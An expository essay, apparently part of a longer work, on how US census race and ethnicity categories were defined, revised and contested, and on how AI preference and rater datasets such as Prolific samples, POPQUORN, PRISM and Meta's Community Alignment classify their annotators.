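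Because people can mark several boxes, the five races and the census's additional "Some other race" box allow 2⁶ − 1, or 63, combinations, and the separate Hispanic question doubles that to 126. No rater pool could fill so many cells, and even the Bureau usually publishes a single total for "two or more races", which puts someone with a Black and a white parent in the same group as someone with a Japanese and a Samoan parent. In 2000, OMB told agencies enforcing civil-rights law to count a person who marked white and one minority race with the minority. The same answer could therefore put a person in one group in a population table and in another in a discrimination case.

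In the 2000 census, 6.8 million people, or 2.4%, marked more than one race. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the number rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to changes in how it designed the question and processed the answers. A pool of 100 raters in census proportions would have had three multiracial members based on the 2010 figures and ten based on the 2020 figures, although the population itself had changed much less.

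### The 2024 revision and its delays

Latinos were one of two groups that fitted the 1997 categories especially badly. Many saw no race on the list that described them and marked "Some other race". Leftover categories like this are usually small enough to ignore, but by 2020 this one held 49.9 million people, alone or with another race, or about 15% of the population. It had overtaken "Black" as the country's second-largest racial category. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star pay particular attention to leftover categories because they hold the people whom the designers of a scheme did not have in mind.

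Bowker and Star also describe how most people stop noticing a classification once it is built into their forms, laws and software. Those it fits badly still notice it, but changing it becomes difficult because so many other systems depend on it. Middle Eastern and North African Americans had spent decades asking for a separate category. In 2020 the Bureau counted about 3.5 million of them from the origins people wrote in, and classed nearly all of these answers as white. They made up roughly 1.5% of everyone who reported being white. If 90% of them objected to a chatbot's reply and 30% of other white people did, the objection rate for the combined white category would be 30.9%.

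OMB's third version of the standard, issued in March 2024, dealt with both problems. It replaced the separate race and Hispanic questions with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and listed "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) alongside the five races. People can still mark more than one category. Agencies must also normally collect more detail within each category, such as Haitian or Nigerian under Black and Lebanese or Iranian under MENA, so analysts who merge the answers can later separate them again.

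According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, some researchers fear that the combined question will blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and reduce the count of Afro-Latinos. Someone who used to answer "Hispanic" to one question and "Black" to the next can now mark only "Hispanic or Latino". Experiments on question wording can test whether people do so.

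Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply. In 2025, under the second Trump administration, OMB moved the deadline to 28 September 2029 without explanation. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that OMB also twice postponed the deadline for agencies to publish their plans, first from September 2025 to March 2026 and then to March 2027. Some conservatives had opposed the revision from the start. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy agenda, warned that the new data might be "skewed to bolster progressive political agendas".

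The delay first affected the American Community Survey, the Bureau's largest survey, which goes to a sample of households every year. In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) was still preparing to use the combined question in that survey and in the 2030 census. In May 2026 it dropped the change planned for the 2027 survey, citing the extra time OMB had given agencies for their plans. The League of Women Voters argued in a public comment that the Bureau's own research supported going ahead with the change. A trial run for the 2030 census in Alabama and South Carolina, which ended in August 2026, also kept the questions from 2020.

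### The proposal to stop asking

On 10 September 2026 the Bureau proposed something far more drastic, which was to leave race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census altogether. The notice, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), starts from the position that the census has one constitutional purpose, dividing House seats among the states. The count for that purpose "should be colorblind", it argues, and race is one of the "immaterial personal characteristics" that ought not to distort it. (The same notice would exclude all noncitizens without green cards from the count that determines House seats, and the Bureau says that each half should stand on its own merits.)

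Justice John Marshall Harlan used the word "colorblind" in 1896, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's approval of segregated railway carriages, and opponents of racial classification have cited him ever since. The Bureau also has practical reasons. Contreras reports that it thinks a shorter form could bring in more replies and that existing government records make some questions unnecessary. Federal race data would not end, because the American Community Survey and other surveys could still ask about race.

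The argument is hard to fault on apportionment. The Fourteenth Amendment ended the three-fifths rule in 1868, and calculating a state's seats doesn't require knowing its residents' race. But race data may be essential for other uses of the census. As the census historian Anderson (2026) points out in *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*, the Constitution leaves the running of the census to Congress, which has long allowed the Bureau to collect more than a headcount. The notice gives a reason why the Constitution doesn't require a race question, but this doesn't show that the Constitution forbids one.

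Most objections concern those other uses. The campaign page Hands Off Our Census' *Write your comment* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier explanation that agencies need the answers to monitor compliance with the Voting Rights Act and the Civil Rights Act. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists further uses in equal employment, banking, and planning health and education services. To test whether a voting district dilutes a minority's vote, courts and map-makers use counts for individual city blocks, which a sample survey can't supply. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) add more generally that states and cities would have no comparable source covering the whole population.

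The change would also harm surveys, because statisticians use the census to design them and correct their results. In a letter included in Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026), 26 senators quote the Bureau's admission that its proposal "deteriorates the accuracy" of poverty, unemployment and cancer rates. The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but the Bureau would gradually lose the full count it uses to check the answers. Commercial survey firms depend on the same figures. Their trade body, the Insights Association, says in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" their work.

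Using government records instead would undo the change that began in 1960. Civil-rights advocates told Contreras that it would give officials, rather than respondents, more power to determine a person's race. The Bureau already combines records this way for some purposes but has not explained whether it would do so for the 2030 count. Matching records is also imperfect. The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), in which former Bureau directors discuss tax records and addresses, cites a report that the Bureau failed to link nearly 6 million records from the tax authority, or about 2.7%. Such failures may be more common in some groups than others.

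The argument about a shorter form looks weaker. The population associations note that the census is already extremely short, that the Bureau has not required people to answer every question, and that many people choose to write in extra detail about their origins. The proposal would also ban a question on sexual orientation. No census has ever asked one, so the ban would save respondents no time, but it would make regulation out of an omission that has so far been a matter of habit and politics.

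The Bureau extended the deadline for comments from 13 October to 2 November. *Hands Off Our Census* (2026) puts the final number of comments at 149,928. An analysis cited by Contreras found that 86% of the 52,424 comments published by mid-October opposed the proposal, though people who write to a federal agency are not a random sample. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the only Republican among the 26 senators who opposed it, and The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts 45 House Republicans who wrote in support.

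In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The Bureau has to send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. New York's attorney general announced on X that the state was exploring legal options (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump administration proposes changes to census that could exclude millions*, 2026). A new president could reverse the plan after taking office in January 2029, with little more than a year left before the count.

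### Invented categories and real treatment

A reader might doubt that these categories deserve defending, since officials invented them, changed their boundaries under pressure and said they had no scientific meaning. Hacking's looping effect also gives advocates of colorblind policy an argument that doesn't depend on the Constitution. If official labels help create the groups being counted, a government that keeps asking about race may help sustain racial divisions.

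In *Dusk of Dawn* (1940), W. E. B. Du Bois imagines someone asking how he can identify a race that has no clear biological boundary. He answers that it is easy, because "the black man is a person who must ride 'Jim Crow' in Georgia." The railway company's category was as invented as any on the census, but it still determined where Du Bois sat. Removing the category from the statistics would not have changed where he sat, and it would have made his situation harder to prove.

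Later evidence supports him. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, giving similar CVs either typically white or typically Black names. Applications with white names received about 50% more callbacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* argues that without the categories, it is harder to see who is falling ill and who is getting help. In both cases, the categories are useful even if the members of a group have nothing in common except how others treat them or what happens to them.

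Using the categories to study values requires a further inference, from what happened to people to what they came to believe. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another have had a bad experience with the police, and that 70% of people with such an experience, but only 30% of those without one, object to a chatbot's advice to trust officers. If the groups differ in no other way, 58% of the first group and 42% of the second will object. This difference is real, but group membership accounts for only about 2.6% of the variance in the raters' verdicts, while the experience itself accounts for 16%. The category could match that figure only if everyone in one group had the experience and nobody in the other did, as was roughly the case with segregation on Georgia's railways in 1940.

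## Question-wording experiments: how the form changes the count

The same people may choose different racial categories on different forms, so a comparison between two racial groups can depend on the form used to sort people into them. The US Census Bureau has tested this since at least the 1990s by sending different versions of its race questions to different households and comparing the answers.

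### One question or two

The Bureau's case for a combined race and ethnicity question, which the 2024 federal standard adopted, rests largely on the 2015 National Content Test. The Bureau sent the test to 1.2 million addresses nationwide, including Puerto Rico, and 51.9% responded (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). It sampled some smaller groups more heavily and later reinterviewed some respondents to check whether they gave the same answers.

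Households received one of three formats. The first had separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, much like the 2010 census. The other two had a single question with "Hispanic" among the options, and differed in how people gave details such as Cuban or Chinese: on blank lines in one, mostly through checkboxes in the other. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, give the main results from the Bureau's full report:

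| Answer, alone or with others | Separate questions | Combined question |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Hispanic | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Some other race | 10.2% | 1.5% |

In a pool of 1,000 people with these proportions, 102 would be "Some other race" on one form and 15 on the other.

Households were randomly assigned a format, so the people answering each one should have been alike in ancestry, age and everything else, apart from small chance differences. Chance can't explain a fall from 10.2% to 1.5% in a sample this large, so the format must have caused it.

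The test is a weaker guide to the makeup of the country. The Bureau got no response from nearly half the addresses, and it mostly reported the format results for people who answered online. For example, the Hispanic share on the separate questions was 11.3%, compared with about 16% in the 2010 census.

Most of the change came from Hispanic respondents. About 70% of them chose only "Hispanic" on the combined question. Just 19% counted as white alone, compared with about half on the separate questions. An analyst with 100 Hispanic raters might therefore place about 50 in the white group using separate questions, but 19 using the combined one.

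Random assignment shows that the form changes the answers, but not which answers are better. To judge that, the Bureau looked at skipped questions and at the repeat interviews. Bentley and Jones (2017) report that 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question on paper, and that Hispanic respondents answered more consistently when they had the combined question with checkboxes. This suggests that they found the combined question easier to answer, though people can also give the same unsatisfactory answer twice.

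The test also addresses the fear that a combined question would reduce the count of Afro-Latinos. Bentley and Jones found no difference between the formats in how many Hispanic respondents identified as Black, but Starr and Pao, working from the full report, say the combined question reduced the share who were Black alone to 1.3%. For a group this small, a change that is barely detectable in a national test could still matter a great deal.

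Smaller changes in wording had smaller effects. Changing the instruction from "mark one or more" to "mark all that apply" raised the share of people choosing several groups from 12.1% to 13.1%. The Bureau also tried dropping the words "race" and "ethnicity" and asking "Which categories describe you?" Some of the 40 Spanish speakers interviewed took *categorías* to mean a ranking from higher to lower.

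A follow-up trial in 2016 covered 70,000 addresses, half of which got separate questions and half a combined one (U.S. Census Bureau, 2018). The combined question again lowered the white and "Some other race" shares, in every age, sex and education group. In telephone interviews, however, the white share was about the same under both formats, so a result from a web form may not carry over to a conversation.

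### A box for Middle Eastern and North African people

Half of the designs in the 2015 test included a separate box for Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin. Nearly 80% of MENA respondents used the box when it was offered, while about 85% reported their origin under "White" when it wasn't.

The second figure partly measures how well people follow directions. On the forms without a MENA box, the Bureau gave Lebanese and Egyptian as examples of white people, and on the others it moved those examples to the MENA box. Because the experiment changed the box and the examples together, we can't tell from it how many Lebanese Americans would have chosen "White" without the examples.

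The Bureau also had to decide who counted as MENA. It compared the definitions of 15 organizations, kept the 19 nationalities that appeared in more than half of them, and added 11 ethnic and regional terms, such as Kurdish and Arab. Then it sampled extra people from groups near the boundary of the definition. Even with a MENA box available, about 70% of Armenian respondents reported under "White" and 94% of Somali respondents under "Black". The Bureau took this as support for excluding both groups. But its forms had listed Somali as an example under "Black", so the Somali figure has the same weakness as the 85%.

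In *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived, nor perceive themselves*, the sociologists Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022) ran a similar experiment and a second one on how other people see MENA Americans. They recruited about 1,100 participants through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for studies.

In the experiment on self-identification, participants of MENA descent saw a list with or without a MENA box. Without it, 80% chose "White" and 15% chose "Some other race". With it, 88% chose MENA, according to Michigan Public (2022), and University of Toronto's *Most Middle Eastern and North African Americans don't identify as 'white'* reports that only 10% chose "White" alone. Participants could choose several options, so some of the 88% also called themselves white. People who join a survey platform may differ from other Americans of MENA descent,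 so the 88% is not a national estimate. But the gap between the two versions is large enough to show that the 2015 result wasn't specific to one government test.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked MENA participants and white participants who were not MENA to classify people from traits such as ancestry, name and religion. Both groups tended to treat MENA traits as signs that a person was MENA rather than white. The official classification therefore did not match how most of these participants described themselves or how they classified others. However, judging someone from a list of traits is very different from meeting them.

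Among people of MENA descent, Muslims, people with no religion, the children of immigrants and those who perceived more discrimination against MENA people were also especially likely to choose the box. Those who choose it may also hold different opinions from those who don't, which matters when comparing ratings.

Suppose half of all raters of MENA descent have felt discriminated against. In that half, 80% object to a chatbot's reply, compared with 40% in the other half, so 60% object overall. If 95% of the first half and 65% of the second choose the MENA box, then 64% of those who choose it object, compared with 45% of those who don't. An analyst who used the box would report 64% for MENA raters, while one who asked where people's grandparents were born would report 60%. The difference is modest, but it would grow if fewer people chose the box or if choosing it were more closely tied to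 opinion.

Because government surveys have no box for Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) people, researchers have to estimate the MENA population from other answers. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives two Pew Research Center estimates for 2024. The lower one, 3.1 million, uses only reported ancestry. The higher one, 5.2 million, also uses birthplace, language, family relationships and answers to the race question. A woman born in Iran who leaves the ancestry question blank could be counted only in the higher estimate.

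The estimate based on ancestry alone misses people who skip the question or name some other origin, while the broader method may include people who wouldn't call themselves MENA. A pool of 1,000 raters that matched population proportions would include nine MENA people under the lower estimate and fifteen under the higher one.

Changes in method can also look like population growth. Pew's broader estimate rose by 580,000 between 2021 and 2024, while the ancestry estimate rose by 168,000. Pew first used answers to the race question in the 2024 figure, which may explain some of the difference.

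### The multiracial boom of 2020

A person's group depends on the form, but an agency can also change the label after the person has answered. Starr and Pao argue that this happened on a huge scale in 2020, when the multiracial share of the population rose from 2.9% to 10.2%.

The 2020 census was the first to ask people who marked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins as well. The Census Bureau's software then compared up to six origins with the boxes each person had marked, and added another race if an origin seemed not to fit. Someone who marked only "White" was also counted as "Some other race" if they wrote "Argentina", or as Black if they wrote "South Africa".

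Two facts support Starr and Pao's view that these changes produced most of the increase. The multiracial share was 3.4% in the Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and 10.2% in the census a year later. A real change in identity would probably have been greatest among the young, but the multiracial count rose almost 700% among people aged 65 and over and much less among younger people.

Latin American origins had an especially large effect because the software assigned them to "Some other race". The number of multiracial Hispanic people rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which accounted for about 70% of the total increase in the multiracial population. The community survey also adopted the new method, and between its 2019 and 2021 editions, the number of Hispanic people recorded as white alone fell by around two thirds, while the number recorded as white and "Some other race" rose about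 eightfold.

In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025) matched people's 2010 census answers with their records in the 2020 community survey. About 80% of those recorded as Hispanic and multiracial in 2020 had identified as Hispanic and white ten years earlier. The researchers attribute the shift to the questionnaire and how answers were processed.

Nobody outside the Bureau can say exactly how much of the rise was real. When Starr and Pao wrote, the Bureau had not published what the 2020 count would have been under the old rules, nor how many people it had reclassified, so they had to work from the community survey. The new form may also have had an effect that didn't depend on the software, if the write-in lines reminded some people of a grandparent and they marked a second box themselves.

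The Bureau accepts that its new methods raised the count, but regards them as improvements. In a 2021 post that Starr and Pao quote, it said the changes were meant to reflect "the complex details of how people identify their race and ethnicity". Starr and Pao reply that having an origin is different from identifying with it. A person who knows she had a Cherokee great-grandmother can write "Cherokee" on the form and still think of herself simply as white.

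The Bureau's position is easier to defend in the Cherokee case than in the South African one. Directive 15 has long defined its races by origins, and by that standard a Cherokee ancestor is relevant. But the white South African's ancestors probably came from Europe, so classifying her as multiracial, Black and white, is wrong by either standard.

The dispute affects quota samples. Suppose a team reserves 10% of its places for multiracial raters, to match the 2020 census, and fills them with people who mark two or more races. If only about 3.4% of the population would do that, the team has given them about three times their share. Most of the people the census counted as multiracial marked only "White", so they fall into the pool's white group.

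### The same people, ten years apart

People also change their own answers. In *America's Churning Races*, Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014) linked about 162 million people's records from the 2000 and 2010 censuses, excluding cases where a neighbour had answered, the Census Bureau had filled in a missing race, or the ages didn't match. Of these people, 9.8 million, or 6.1%, had a different race or Hispanic origin in the second census.

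The linked records underrepresent the groups whose answers changed most. Applying each group's rate of change to everyone counted in 2000 raises the estimate to 8.3%. The differences between groups are far larger than that correction:

| Answer (non-Hispanic people only) | In 2000 | In 2010 | In both years | Share of those with this answer in either year who had it in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
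| White | 124.8 million | 124.2 million | 122.8 million | 97% |
| Black | 15.5 million | 15.3 million | 14.9 million | 94% |
| Asian | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | 5.3 million | 91% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1,046,000 | 1,043,000 | 723,000 | 53% |
| Pacific Islander | 153,000 | 155,000 | 100,000 | 48% |
| White and Black | 417,000 | 498,000 | 249,000 | 37% |
| White and American Indian | 576,000 | 650,000 | 135,000 | 12% |

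The American Indian total fell by only 2,903, although 322,301 people had left the category and 319,398 had joined it. An analyst comparing two surveys taken ten years apart would have found a group of about the same size and might easily have assumed that it contained the same people.

People gradually rethinking who they are over a decade may explain little of the 6.1%, because answers also change over much shorter periods. When the Bureau interviewed people again soon after the 2000 census, 8% gave a different race, and after the 2010 census 6% did. In a study of teenagers, 12% reported one race at school and another at home. Anders and colleagues found changes even between a census form and a survey form from the same year.

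Some of the changes have ordinary explanations. One parent may have filled in the form in 2000 and the other in 2010. The Bureau also added an instruction in 2010 that Hispanic origins are not races "for this census". Probably between 0.2% and 1.2% of the matched records belong to two different people, which exaggerates change most in the smallest groups.

Liebler and colleagues point out that if a highly educated woman changes her answer from one group to another, average education falls in the first group and rises in the second, though nobody's schooling has changed. Groups' average ratings can shift in the same way without any rater changing a rating. Anders and colleagues also found that people with lower incomes changed their answers more often, so those who move between groups are not a random sample.

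### When the form changes the gap

Suppose 70% of raters in one group and 30% in another group of equal size object to a reply. If a different form moves a random tenth of each group into the other, the rates become 66% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the share of the variance that the grouping captures falls from 16% to about 10%, although no rating has changed. If the people who move have unusual opinions, the gap can shrink further or grow. A reported difference between groups therefore depends partly on the form, and readers need to know the exact question, the options and any later recoding before comparing results across studies.

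A comparison of non-Hispanic Black and white raters should hardly depend on the form's wording, because nearly everyone in those groups answers the same way each time. Comparisons involving Hispanic, MENA, Native American or multiracial raters are much more sensitive to the wording. These groups are mostly small, so a few people moving in or out can noticeably change a group's average.

None of these experiments measured values. A man of Lebanese descent who marks "White" on one form and "MENA" on another has the same views both times. The experiments don't show whether MENA raters would disagree with other white raters about a chatbot's reply.

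A test that began in November 2025 is closer to the problem AI developers face, because it examines how changing the race question affects other statistics. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes a trial of the 2024 standard in the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The Bureau planned to examine how the new question affects the racial distribution, labour force estimates, survey weights and missing answers. An AI developer could run a similar test by randomly giving half its raters one demographic form and half another, then checking whether the gaps between groups stay the same.

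## Dataset documents: where rater pools get their categories

An AI team that wants raters in census proportions can buy a ready-made sample from a recruitment platform. The sample comes with the platform's categories, so the team doesn't have to write its own race question. Prolific, where Maghbouleh and colleagues found their participants, opened such a service to all its customers in July 2019. Cho (2019) promised a sample from the US or the UK with "a single click" in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!*. POPQUORN and PRISM, two datasets built to study how raters differ, both used the service.

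### Fifty cells

Prolific offers representative samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom. Its standard version matches the population on sex, five age bands and five ethnic groups: White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other. The company says the ethnic groups follow the recommendations of the UK's Office for National Statistics, and it uses them in both countries. An American sample therefore has no quota for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Hispanic people, the largest minority in the United States.

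Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 cells. Prolific first gives every cell one place, then divides the remaining places by each cell's share of the national population and rounds to whole people. The smallest sample it sells is 300 people, which leaves 250 places after the first step. A cell with 0.2% of the population gets 1 + 250 × 0.002 = 1.5 places, which rounds to one or two people, whereas strict proportion would give it 0.6.

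At this size, the guaranteed places make the sample more mixed than the country. An ethnic group with 60% of the population gets 10 + 250 × 0.6, or 160 of the 300 places (53%). This helps a team that wants to hear from everyone, but one person's answers can't show whether that person is typical of their cell. Even in a sample of 4,500, the maximum for the standard US version, the 0.2% cell would have only about ten people.

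Prolific uses members' answers to its screening questions to decide who qualifies, and mostly fills places first come, first served. If some places are still open after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them. Prolific may then also move a place to another sex or ethnic group to keep the overall proportions close.

Prolific measures a sample's accuracy by counting how many of the three traits each person shares with the original description of their place. Suppose a sample of 1,000 has ten places for Asian women aged 55 or over, and younger Asian women take all ten. Each of them still matches on two of the three traits. If everyone else matches on all three, the sample scores 2,990 out of 3,000, or 99.7%, even though it includes no Asian women aged 55 or over.

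A team that wants to match raters on politics instead has to choose a different sample, which replaces the five ethnic groups with Republican, Democrat and Independent. One US version matches on both politics and ethnicity, but only for up to 1,200 people. No version matches on religion, education or income, though Prolific says it plans to add education and socio-economic status.

### Where Hispanic and Middle Eastern raters end up

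Prolific classifies Americans using a British list of five ethnic groups, which doesn't include "Hispanic". A Mexican American woman may choose White, Mixed or Other, and her choice determines which quota she fills. A Lebanese American man has a similar problem, made worse by differences in official statistics. The US government has long counted people like him as white, while the census in England and Wales lists "Arab" under "Other ethnic group".

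Prolific has also asked its members a longer ethnicity question, with Latino/Hispanic and Middle Eastern among the options. Researchers can screen for such groups in an ordinary study, but not in a representative sample, where Prolific only lets them exclude particular people or earlier participants, so a large group of MENA raters has to be recruited separately. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, recruited separately for two other groups that their main comparison couldn't cover, and found 79 Indigenous and 197 transgender participants in eight days.

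The missing quota for Hispanic participants probably has a large effect. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's representative option. About 8% were Hispanic, compared with 19% in census estimates, so the sample had roughly 121 Hispanic people instead of 287. A second sample, which the survey company Ipsos and other panels recruited to match the census on more traits, was 17.7% Hispanic. Prolific also requires participants to be fluent in the country's language, which would exclude some Hispanic adults even with a quota.

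Other platforms do set a Hispanic/Latino quota. CloudResearch's *How to Gather Demographically-Representative Samples in Online Studies* describes a census template that includes one alongside quotas for age, gender and ethnicity.

### What four datasets recorded

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, present POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 responses from 1,484 Americans. Different groups of raters judged how offensive comments were, rated emails for politeness, rewrote emails or answered reading questions. The researchers recruited them through Prolific's representative option and then gave them a second demographic questionnaire, so that people could decide what to disclose. This one did include "Hispanic or Latino" as a race. Prolific had therefore selected the raters by one set of categories, and Pei and Jurgens reported on them by another. (They also wrote that Prolific's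 categories came from US census questions, whereas Prolific's current help page credits the British statistics office. Either Prolific has changed its scheme or one of the two accounts is wrong.)

When Pei and Jurgens analysed the offensiveness ratings, they removed categories with very few people, which excluded 16 of the 262 raters and left White, Black, Asian and Hispanic as the only races. A Native American rater could have contributed 50 ratings to the dataset without appearing in any row of the results.

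For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. No fixed list of ethnic groups or religions would suit so many countries, so they asked participants to describe their own. Participants gave 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion.

To compare groups, the researchers then had to sort the answers into categories. They tried a language model first, but it made mistakes, such as labeling people who wrote "american" as white. Two of the researchers checked the labels by hand and agreed on 94% of them for ethnicity and 96% for religion. When an answer like "american" was ambiguous, they used the person's answer to Prolific's simplified ethnicity question if they had it, which brought Prolific's five groups back into a dataset that had deliberately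 avoided a list.

The sorted PRISM pool had 969 White raters, 122 Black, 122 Hispanic, 95 Asian and 68 of mixed ethnicity, but only 14 Middle Eastern or Arab raters and 8 Indigenous ones. Kirk and colleagues merged the last two groups into "Other" for their statistical analyses, though they warned that such a mixed category has little real-world meaning. To compare the US sample with the census, they put Hispanic raters into "Other" as well. They then dropped some raters to bring the sample closer to census proportions. The remaining 230 people still included too few in "Other", and no Asian women aged 45 to 54 because the original sample had none.

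Anyone can undo this merging, because the researchers released the raters' own words. They also asked each person to describe their values and core beliefs in a few sentences. Later researchers can therefore group raters by what they consider important instead of by ethnicity, which few rater forms allow.

The toxicity ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues studied come from a larger American dataset, which Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Kumar's team asked how important religion was to each rater but not which religion they followed, so a devout Baptist would share a category with a devout Muslim. PRISM has the opposite gap because its researchers assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, whether the person believed in it or only felt they belonged to it. There, a devout Baptist would share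 a category with a lapsed Catholic.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers 3,603 raters in five countries. It has an "ethnicity" label for each country, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that the label means something different in almost every one:

| Country | Groups under "ethnicity" |
|---|---|
| United States | White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Other |
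| Brazil | White, Brown/Mixed, Black, Yellow, Indigenous |
| France | Immigrant, non-immigrant |
| Italy | Italian, foreign national |
| India | Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, Other |

The Meta researchers explain that France, Italy and India publish few or no official figures on ethnicity, so they used substitutes such as language and immigration status. They warn that these may miss some groups. For instance, a woman born in France to Algerian parents is grouped with a woman whose family has lived in Brittany for centuries. In northern India, a Brahmin, a Dalit and a Muslim whose first language is Hindi would normally all count as Indo-Aryan.

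The team also recorded education and politics. It had planned to balance the pool on education but gave up, partly because the work required English in every country. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The team selected a subset of 2,215 raters roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

Balancing those three traits did not balance the raters' politics. In the full US pool, 32.8% of raters leaned left and 16.8% leaned right. In the balanced subset, the figures were 33.7% and 14.5%, a slightly larger imbalance.

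| Dataset | Ethnicity or race | What happened to the answers | Other traits | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | List with a Hispanic option | Analysts left out rare categories | Age, gender, education | Religion, politics |
| PRISM | Raters' own words | Researchers sorted 264 answers into a few groups | Age, gender, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country | Politics, income |
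| Kumar and colleagues | List | Researchers kept each rater's answers with the ratings | Age, gender, education, sexual orientation, politics, parenthood, importance of religion | Which religion |
| Community Alignment | A different list for each country | Some US raters fall under "Other" | Age, gender, education, politics | Religion, caste |

None of the four datasets has a category for disability or caste. Their closest measures of social class are education and, in PRISM, employment status. Combining their categories would not give a complete demographic profile of any rater, because no rater answered all the questions.

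Later projects inherit these choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM raters' profiles for experiments on personalised models, so it depends on the questions in the original survey. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country preference dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. It compares its data for India and Brazil with data from Community Alignment, selecting the latter's raters by country alone. The comparison therefore treats all the Indian raters as representing India, regardless of how Meta divided them. Recruitment can also influence the categories at the design stage, as it did for DIVE, a Google dataset of image-safety ratings whose designers chose ethnic groups that Prolific could supply.

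### What laboratories and hate speech researchers disclose

Kirk and colleagues collected figures from five papers in which AI companies described the people who trained their early models. Twenty-eight American crowdworkers supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant. Nineteen were white, one was Black, one was Hispanic, and none was 55 or older. OpenAI had demographic answers from only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors behind its instruction-following models. Of those who answered, 58% were Asian, 22% were from the Philippines, 22% were from Bangladesh, and 17% were from the United States. DeepMind's 533 respondents all lived in the United Kingdom.

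These figures describe whole pools, so they show who was missing but not who disagreed. The comparisons Anthropic released, for example, don't identify which rater made which choice. The papers are from 2020 to 2022, and their models are long out of date. Meta's account of Community Alignment is much more detailed, but it covers a public research dataset, not the people who rate answers for Meta's own products.

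Academic researchers often disclose even less. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hate speech and other abusive language in 36 languages. For 78 of them, or 58%, the creators reported no rater demographics at all. The rest reported these traits:

| Trait | Datasets that report it, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Age | 33 |
| Gender | 33 |
| Language | 32 |
| Education | 18 |
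| Nationality or other location | 18 |
| Profession, income or similar | 10 |
| Sexual orientation | 6 |
| Politics | 3 |

Much online abuse targets people for being gay, but a researcher could use at most six of these datasets to study whether gay and straight raters judge such abuse differently. The true number may be lower, because a paper can describe its rater pool without linking the description to individual ratings. For most of the datasets, the creators also merged the ratings into one label per item, using a simple majority vote in 48 datasets. In nine datasets, they discarded items on which raters disagreed.

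Some teams have a good reason to disclose little about their annotators. Several of these datasets had only a handful of annotators, and listing the age, gender and sexual orientation of three people in one research group could easily identify them. Disclosing little is harder to justify for large crowdsourced pools, where publishing totals would expose nobody. Pei and Jurgens cite an earlier review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which gave detailed information about annotators. That review used a stricter standard, so the two counts can't show whether reporting has improved.

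### How machine learning papers choose racial categories

Studies of algorithmic fairness, which test whether AI systems treat groups equally, must also decide which people to group together. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues criticise the field for treating race as a fixed property of a person. They argue that race has several dimensions, including how people identify and how others classify them, and that researchers should choose the dimension that suits their question.

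Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether a racial label such as "Asian" meant the same thing in different collections of face photographs. They trained a separate classifier on each collection to reproduce how that collection assigned race, then compared how the classifiers labelled the same faces. The collections used similar labels, but each had its own racial system behind them, and some categories were much less consistent than others.

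The labels in those collections generally recorded how someone looked to others, whereas raters describe themselves, so rater pools may not be inconsistent to the same degree. Still, the "ethnicity" column in Community Alignment clearly has the same problem, since it groups people by race in the United States and by nationality in Italy.

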